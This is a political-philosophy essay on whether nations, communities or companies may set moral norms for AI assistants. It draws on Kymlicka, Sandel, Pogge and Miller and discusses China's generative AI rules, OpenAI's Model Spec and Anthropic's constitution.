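Kymlicka rules out many norms that a group may want. He supports external protections, which shield a minority from the economic and political power of the larger society. He rejects internal restrictions, which a group imposes to stop its own members from questioning or abandoning its customs. Making an assistant fluent in a minority language protects the minority from outside pressure. Hiding the shelter from the first woman restricts a member of the group, so under his theory her community has no right to demand it.

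Some policies protect a community but also limit its members' choices. Kymlicka defends Canadian rules that stop indigenous people from selling land in their communities' homelands to outsiders. The rules protect the community from richer buyers, but as Knight points out, a member who wants to leave has to give up her home for less than its market value. The same problem could arise if a community asked for a version of an AI assistant that taught its children only in their own language and from its own books. This might keep the language alive while making it harder for the children to learn about other ways of life.

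The people who speak for a community may not bear such costs themselves. Feminist critics of multiculturalism, whose arguments the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, warn that protections for a group can strengthen its more powerful members. To present a united front, leaders may also exaggerate how much members agree. If a developer consults only community leaders about marriage, it may hear mostly from people who arrange marriages and seldom from the daughters whose marriages are arranged.

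Knight derives a very different policy from the same concern about unchosen disadvantage. He argues that minorities sometimes do better by gradually joining the larger society, which usually offers more options. He would have the state accept the minority's language in public life at first, then phase it out over several generations while schools prepare children for the change. An assistant built on this principle might put more effort into teaching English to young Swahili speakers than into improving its own Swahili.

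That would do nothing for the grandmother, and it might make it harder for her grandchildren to talk to her. Knight accepts that assimilation can strain people's sense of who they are, which is why he wants it to be slow. But if nobody should be worse off because of their culture, we have to compare how people would fare under each policy. We can't decide whether to preserve a culture or help people leave it just from the fact that they didn't choose it.

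### Parents, languages and convictions

Nationality is only one of many things that people do not choose. When the historian Gertrude Himmelfarb replied to Nussbaum's 1994 essay, she accused cosmopolitans of denying "the givens of life", among which she listed parents, religion, culture and nationality. Her list suggests an objection to the principle that unchosen features are irrelevant to how we treat people:

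1. An assistant should give no weight to anything its user did not choose.
2. Users did not choose their parents, their first language or most of their deepest convictions.
3. Therefore an assistant should give no weight to any of these.

An assistant that followed this principle would be useless as an adviser. If the first woman said she loved her parents and was afraid of losing them, it would have to ignore both facts. It could not even consider her first language when deciding how to reply.

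Making an exception for convictions that people choose would not help much. Someone who converts to Islam at thirty chooses it for reasons that convince her, and her upbringing helped determine what she finds convincing. *A Theory of Justice* makes a similar point about the willingness to work hard. *Liberalism and the Problem of Cultural Membership* (2015), a critical study of Kymlicka, opens with the philosopher Charles Larmore's account of Hegel's idea that moral conviction comes from training and socialization and cannot arise from "autonomous decision".

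If unchosen values had no authority, an individual's own values, being unchosen too, would count for no more than her nation's. A person-centred standard would then require the assistant to serve each person without considering anything she cares about.

This is a strong objection to the uniformity claim, which depends on the principle in step 1 or something close to it. It doesn't defeat the equal-service claim, since an assistant can consider a woman's religion to serve her well without making her worse off because of her religion.

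The objection also fails to show that nationality deserves the same weight as the other items on the list. In *Cosmopolitanism and boredom*, Robbins notices that Himmelfarb puts nationality last, after a dash, so that it seems to share the warmth of parents and family. But a woman who has lived with her parents for twenty years will never meet most of her compatriots, so her parents' wishes may matter to her decision even if her compatriots' opinions do not.

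### Sandel on the self and its attachments

The American philosopher Michael Sandel made a deeper criticism of how liberals think about choice. In *Liberalism and the Limits of Justice* (1982), he argued that Rawls relies on a self that exists prior to its aims and attachments. If a person can choose principles of justice behind the veil of ignorance, her attachments seem like possessions she could give up and still be herself.

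Sandel thinks this misdescribes people. Some of our ties partly make us who we are, and we discover them instead of choosing them. A daughter who wonders what she owes her parents is trying to understand what it means to be their daughter, as well as which of her preferences is stronger. Sandel argues that a person stripped of every such tie would be no freer, and would have no character and nothing to guide her choices.

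Schmer-Galunder applies a related criticism to AI. She argues that AI systems treat people as self-contained individuals, while many societies think people become persons through their relationships. One of her examples is Ubuntu, an African philosophy that ties rights and responsibilities to the community. She overstates the case when she says such ideas are nowhere to be found in AI datasets, since language models can describe Ubuntu when asked. But an assistant that can describe an idea may still not use it when giving advice.

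Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, also doubt that morality starts from reason alone. They side with Rorty against the Kantian tradition, which tries to derive political life from people's rationality. They describe a community's sense of appropriate behaviour as dependent on culture and "thick", a term they take from the political philosopher Michael Walzer. Walzer thought people first learn the full morality of a particular community, and only later pick out the thinner principles they share with strangers. Much of this learning never becomes an explicit rule. People know how close to stand in conversation, but would struggle to write the rule down for a machine.

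Leibo and colleagues say that standards of appropriateness are often arbitrary, though not in Miller's senses of the word. They mean that people follow a convention because others have followed it before, though a different one might have worked just as well. An arbitrary norm can still give us a good reason to follow it. There is no deep reason to drive on the left, but where everyone does, a visitor should too, because drivers will crash if they don't coordinate. Someone who wants a daughter to obey her parents has to show that obedience solves a comparable problem, and that the burden on her is one she could reasonably accept.

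Appeals to unchosen ties can also protect the people who benefit from them. Robbins recalls that Sandel argued against cosmopolitanism using the example of Mrs Jellyby from Dickens's *Bleak House*, who neglects her children because she is preoccupied with Africa. Robbins answers with Mr Vholes, a lawyer in the same novel who keeps reminding everyone that he has a family to support. His devotion to his family becomes an excuse for opposing legal reforms that would hurt his business. Similarly, parents may sincerely tell a daughter that a marriage is her duty to the family when it also brings them money or status.

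### The capacity to revise one's values

Kantians can answer Sandel without imagining a person who has no attachments. They can say that a woman has authority over her own life because she can examine her values and change them, wherever they came from. Knight quotes Rawls's remark that citizens are "capable of revising and changing" their ideas of a good life on reasonable grounds. Kymlicka gave Sandel a similar answer in 1989, arguing that we can question any one of our commitments without setting them all aside at once. A woman might reject a proposed husband because of her religion, and years later question her religion because of how it treated her sister.

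An individual's values can count for more than her nation's, even though she chose neither, because she can reconsider her own values when she has reason to and her compatriots cannot do that for her. If she examines a national custom and accepts it, an assistant should take it seriously as one of her values. This explanation does not rest on a difference in luck, since nobody chooses to be a rational agent either.

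Some communities would reject this answer because they think members should not question certain beliefs. Knight reports William Galston's complaint that Kymlicka demands a "forced shift of basic group identity" from cultures that do not value autonomy. Barry's position is less demanding than that complaint suggests. He wrote that a society owes its members the opportunity to change their minds about religion, whether or not they use it. A woman who has decided to obey her parents can hear the opposing arguments and still obey. But a community that wants to keep her from hearing them would have to give up that control. Knight thinks freedom and equality justify this loss, though the communities Galston has in mind have no reason to agree.

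Kantians also have to decide how much information a person needs to examine her values. Kymlicka says people should be able to judge their beliefs using the information and arguments their own culture provides. Knight thinks this is too narrow, because we can evaluate our values fully only by comparing them with those of other cultures. On Kymlicka's view, an assistant could tell the first woman only about people in her own country who reject arranged marriage. On Knight's view, it should also be able to tell her how families elsewhere handle the choice, and to tell the second woman why some people value arranged marriages.

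Neither version determines what the assistant should recommend, which depends on the woman's own values. Until she states them, the assistant has to start from somebody's idea of what parents and children owe each other. If Leibo and colleagues are right, no such idea is free of culture. A developer can still have the assistant show her the idea it starts from and let her replace it.

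## May a state or people still set norms for the AI its members use?

Suppose the first woman's country holds a referendum on AI, and most voters want assistants to remind daughters of their duty to their parents. She still did not choose to be born there, but the assistant now has a different reason to follow the norm. A developer who trains a model on survey answers is guessing her values from her nationality, whereas after the referendum the assistant would be carrying out a decision in which she had a vote.

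A country's citizens make decisions together deliberately, even though being born there is an accident. Someone born in Britain has to obey its speed limits because they are the law, and it would be odd for her to object that she never chose to be British. French tourists have to obey them too. The limits get their authority from who made them and how, so we have to examine both to judge whether the limits are legitimate.

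### Groups that count through their members

Pogge's individualism leaves room for this kind of authority, since he says that nations matter indirectly. If people are safer or freer when they govern themselves, concern for those people gives a cosmopolitan a reason to let them do so.

Pogge (1992), in *Cosmopolitanism and sovereignty*, proposed a "vertical dispersal of sovereignty" instead of giving the state all of this power. Authority would be spread over nested territorial units, from neighbourhoods and towns through provinces and states to the whole world. No level would dominate the others, and people would divide their loyalties among them. He expected this to make peace more likely, reduce severe poverty and oppression, strengthen global democracy and slow ecological damage. Someone whose national government mistreated her, for instance, could appeal to a higher level or get help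 from a lower one.

Pogge wanted decisions to be as local as possible, but he also thought that everyone whom a decision significantly and legitimately affects should have a roughly equal chance to influence it. A neighbourhood can therefore choose its own street lamps, while everyone along a river should have a say about what goes into it. He would also let the inhabitants of a territory vote to join a neighbouring political unit that was willing to have them, or to form a new one if there were enough of them.

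In *Europa y una federación global*, Pogge (1997) argued that Kant could not choose between a weak league of states and a dangerous world government because Kant wrongly believed that sovereignty is indivisible. Pogge gave the emerging European Union as an example of the option in between.

If we divided authority over AI in this way, a global body might require every assistant to tell people in danger how to get help. Each state would write its own marriage law, which the assistant would have to describe correctly, and a school district would choose the books for its AI tutor. The advice a woman gets about her marriage mainly affects her and her family, so under Pogge's test, voters in a distant city have little claim to decide it.

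Mikalsen (2019) gives the state a larger role, on Kantian grounds. He argues that people have a right not to be subject to each other's arbitrary choices, and that only public institutions with the power to enforce rules can secure this right. When two neighbours claim the same field, for example, each is at the other's mercy until a court can settle the dispute. On this view, respect for persons requires respect for state sovereignty, including non-intervention and self-determination.

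This is a good reason to want courts, but the first woman has no such dispute with her compatriots about what an assistant tells her. If the state made the assistant hide the shelter from her, it would also make her more dependent on her parents' choices, which is the kind of dependence the state was supposed to protect her from.

### Moore's objection and Caney's reply

Caney's two scope arguments, for civil rights and for equal opportunity, extend principles across borders by pointing to features that people everywhere share. In *Justice Within Different Borders*, Moore (2007) examined the central claim of Caney's book, that there is no reason to treat the global sphere differently from the domestic one. She objects that both arguments overlook the value of self-governing communities.

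The objection is strong because the features Caney points to, such as needing food or being able to choose a religion, belong to individuals and leave out what people do together. Suppose two countries both protect free speech but have different libel laws, which their citizens settled on after years of argument. An international body could replace both laws with a third that was just as good. Nobody's speech would be less free, but the citizens would have lost the power to decide for themselves.

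Caney answered in *Justice, Borders and the Cosmopolitan Ideal*, published the same year. He referred readers to his other work on democracy and global institutions, where he argues that people should have a say in the institutions that govern them, but those institutions must respect everyone's rights and fair shares. On this view, communities can govern themselves, but only within limits set by those rights and shares.

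Some of these limits follow from the idea of self-government. If citizens cannot read criticism of a law or argue against it, they have hardly governed themselves by passing it. Defenders of self-governing communities therefore have their own reason to oppose political censorship of AI. Moore's objection matters more where several rules would all respect people's rights and someone must choose one, as with the libel laws. A single worldwide rulebook for AI would take many of these choices away from the people who have to live with them.

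### Miller on choices and their consequences

Miller argues that national self-determination has little point if other people cancel its results. Suppose two countries of the same size each receive $100 billion from selling oil. One country's citizens vote to spend the money at once, while the other's vote to invest it at 3 percent a year after inflation. After 24 years the second country has about $203 billion. If a global authority then equalised the two countries' wealth, the second country would keep about half of this. If there were 100 such countries and only one had invested, it would keep about $2 billion. Its citizens could still vote, but the vote would hardly affect how well off they were.

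Cosmopolitans answer that many people who bear the consequences did not make the choice. A girl born in the spending country 20 years later has worse schools because of a vote held before she was born, and a man who voted to invest lives with the same schools. Telling either of them "your country chose this" treats the nation as one person with one will, which is hard to reconcile with Pogge's individualism.

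The answer is better for the girl than for the man. In *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007), Miller compares a nation to an employee-run firm that pollutes a river. He thinks even the employees who opposed the polluting process should help pay for the clean-up, because they had a fair say and shared in the firm's profits. That may be true of the man, but the girl had no say. We could give her generation an equal start and still let adults bear the results of their own votes. Miller could reply that people vote largely with their children in mind, so giving the children an equal start would also cancel much of what the voters were trying to do.

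The argument is weaker for AI than for oil money. A country has to make a single decision about a common fund, and the outvoted minority has to accept it. An assistant can answer every user differently at almost no extra cost, so a majority can have the advice it wants without imposing it on anyone else. Voters need common rules for things they share, such as official forms, evidence in court or the tutor in a state school, but they need a further reason to bind the minority on private advice.

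### China's rules

China has one of the clearest national rules. The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* in July 2023. Under Article 4, both providers and users of generative AI must respect social morality and uphold the "Core Socialist Values", an official list of twelve that includes equality, harmony and patriotism. The services may not generate content that the law prohibits, such as calls to overthrow the socialist system. The Measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, but not companies or universities that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public.

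These rules still applied in late 2026. Providers have to file any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. According to the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice on registered generative AI services (2026), companies had filed 1,245 services by 31 October, including 133 in the previous two months. Another 955 applications that use a filed model had gone through a simpler local registration.

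Later rules have added to Article 4 without replacing it. Mondaq's *China's Key Developments in Artificial Intelligence Governance in 2025* describes a new article on AI in the Cybersecurity Law and a duty, since September 2025, to label AI-generated content. An official practice guide from the same month puts serious violations of the core socialist values in the same category as large data leaks. Under the guide, providers should report such incidents to the authorities at once if there are five within 24 hours, if they affect more than 10,000 users, or if they might harm society. In July 2026 the Cyberspace Administration (2026) published draft rules, open for comment until 2 August, that would require all internet information services to uphold the leadership of the Communist Party and take the core socialist values as their guide.

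State agencies decide all this, and a user who disagrees cannot opt out. She cannot turn the values off in a Chinese service, and under Article 20 of the Measures the regulator can have foreign services blocked if they break the rules. She also cannot help vote the government out, since China has no competitive national elections. Miller's argument about self-determination is therefore a poor defence of Article 4, because he defends decisions that a people makes and requires that all sections of the community can debate them.

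But Article 4 does not classify users by nationality. A German engineer in Shanghai gets the same restricted service as her Chinese colleagues, and a Chinese student in Berlin can use a German service. The article also requires providers to prevent discrimination based on ethnicity, belief and nationality.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules

American developers write their own rules and apply them in many countries. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, ranks instructions in five levels of authority. Root rules come first, and nobody can override them in a conversation. System rules come second, and only OpenAI can change them. Instructions from developers who build products on its models rank third, and instructions from users rank fourth. Guidelines come last, and the context of a conversation can be enough to override them.

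The duty to comply with local law is a system rule, so neither developers nor users can switch it off. OpenAI limits this duty with red lines that hold in every country. It will not let its models be used for persecution, mass surveillance or undermining human autonomy, and it says the models will still provide safety-critical information where these principles require it. A shelter's address seems to qualify if a woman is in danger. But if a law forbids naming the shelter, it is unclear whether the promise to provide safety-critical information takes priority over the rule against disclosing content omitted for legal reasons.

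OpenAI says that on moral questions its model should by default describe the relevant laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a side, but should say plainly that fundamental violations of human rights, such as slavery, are wrong. It gives the example of a user who asks about the jirga, a council of elders that settles disputes in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan. The recommended answer says that many communities value jirgas and that some jirga rulings have been criticized on human rights grounds. OpenAI rejects an answer that says modern courts should probably replace jirgas.

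Under this default, ChatGPT should not tell either woman whether a daughter ought to obey her parents. It should tell both that forcing someone to marry is wrong, if that counts as a fundamental violation. It probably does, since the Universal Declaration of Human Rights requires the free and full consent of both spouses. Either woman can still ask for an answer from the point of view of her family's tradition, because users may override the default.

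Under the *Model Spec*, a regional version of ChatGPT may override it only where "legal compliance" requires the change. A statute could therefore in principle change what ChatGPT says about marriage, within the red lines. OpenAI's 2026 statement on localization repeats the commitment without this exception, although it mentions content that the law requires OpenAI to omit. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list no change on this point in the revisions of December 2025 and August 2026. OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully follow the *Model Spec*.

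Other companies' products have fewer protections. OpenAI encourages developers to make the same promises it makes for ChatGPT but does not require it. In one of its examples, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and OpenAI notes that the user may not know about the instruction. OpenAI says people who dislike such a product can always use ChatGPT, but this is true only where OpenAI offers it.

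OpenAI says it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level" if its models followed the company's own view of what is good for society. That is a reason to leave many choices to users, but OpenAI still decides which ones. It has asked the public for comments and made some changes in response, though nobody outside the company has a vote.

Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. It gives the most weight to instructions from Anthropic, followed by those from "operators", the businesses that build products on Claude, and then those from users. Operators can restrict topics and change many defaults, but they may not turn Claude against its users. Regardless of the operator's instructions, Claude should tell users what it cannot help with, so that they can look elsewhere, and should give basic safety information when someone's life is at risk. On contested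 political questions, it should normally offer balanced information without giving its own opinions.

A government that built a service on Claude would presumably be an operator, with the same powers over Claude as a bank or an airline. It could have Claude refuse to discuss marriage at all, but Claude would then have to tell the first woman that it could not help, so she could ask someone else.

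### Versions for particular countries

Governments can also commission their own version of a chatbot. In *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, Albergotti (2026) reports that OpenAI is working with the technology company G42 on a planned ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates that would fit the country's political outlook and speech restrictions. OpenAI officials told him that this version was for the Emirati government, and that the public would still have access to the ordinary ChatGPT, subject to Emirati law.

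A resident who dislikes the government's version can therefore use the other one. An official who has to use it at work has less choice. OpenAI's promises about objectivity and marking omissions may not cover the government's version, because it is not a consumer product like ChatGPT, though the red lines do. It could also affect people outside the government. If an official asks the assistant to summarise complaints about a ministry and it leaves out the political ones, the people who complained may never find out why nobody answered them. Most residents of the Emirates are foreign citizens with no vote there, so we cannot assume they share the political outlook the government chooses.

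Many national agreements do not set norms of this kind. In November 2026 OpenAI announced a partnership with Chile to help public offices adopt AI, train civil servants and support local start-ups. If a Chilean tax office runs better because it uses the same assistant as everyone else, that does not subject Chileans to a Chilean morality. The pilot for Estonian students goes a little further because it follows the national curriculum. But schools have to teach some curriculum, and students can still ask the ordinary ChatGPT the same question at home.

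Cost can make opting out harder. According to TechRadar's *‘Other governments will be watching this closely’*, South Korea has started testing free AI for the public. If a government offers a free assistant and a comparable private one costs $20 a month, poor people will depend most on the government's version. The free assistant could help them a great deal, but their dependence would give the government a stronger duty to keep political preferences out of it.

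### What the accident of birth explains

Few of these rules depend on the user's nationality, so the argument from moral arbitrariness counts against fewer of them than we might expect.

| Rule | What it depends on | Objection from the accident of birth | Other objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 4 of China's Measures | Where a company offers the service | People born in China are likely to know less than people born elsewhere | Censorship, and no way to opt out |
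| OpenAI's default on moral questions | The kind of question | None | A company decides for everyone |
| OpenAI's compliance with local law | Where the user or developer is | The same as for the law in question | Dissenters may have had no say in that law |
| The planned version for the UAE government | Working for that government | Weak, since officials usually chose their job | Political slant, which may also affect the public |
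| A model that infers values from nationality | The user's presumed nationality | Strong if it gives her worse advice | Stereotyping |

We can separate the objections to Article 4 by comparing two users. A Norwegian who moves to Shanghai for a better job has chosen to live under Chinese rules, so she is not worse off through bad luck, whereas her neighbour was born there. If an assistant hides news of a local epidemic from both, they have equally good reason to complain. They were wronged because somebody kept information from them that they needed, and Caney's scope argument for civil rights explains this better than luck does.

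Luck does matter if the government says that people who stay in China have accepted its rules. The Norwegian can go home, but her neighbour would need another country to admit her, and would have to leave behind her family and perhaps her language. In 1748, David Hume made a similar point when he compared people who live under a government they never agreed to with a man who was carried onto a ship while asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea. Staying on board doesn't show that the man accepts the captain's authority.

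The same is true of the woman who lost the referendum. Unlike the man on the ship, she had a vote, but she did not choose the voters who outnumbered her. If the new law only makes the reminder about duty a default, she can switch it off and her neighbours can keep it. If the law forbids her to switch it off, the majority has to explain why it needs to control what she reads about her own marriage.
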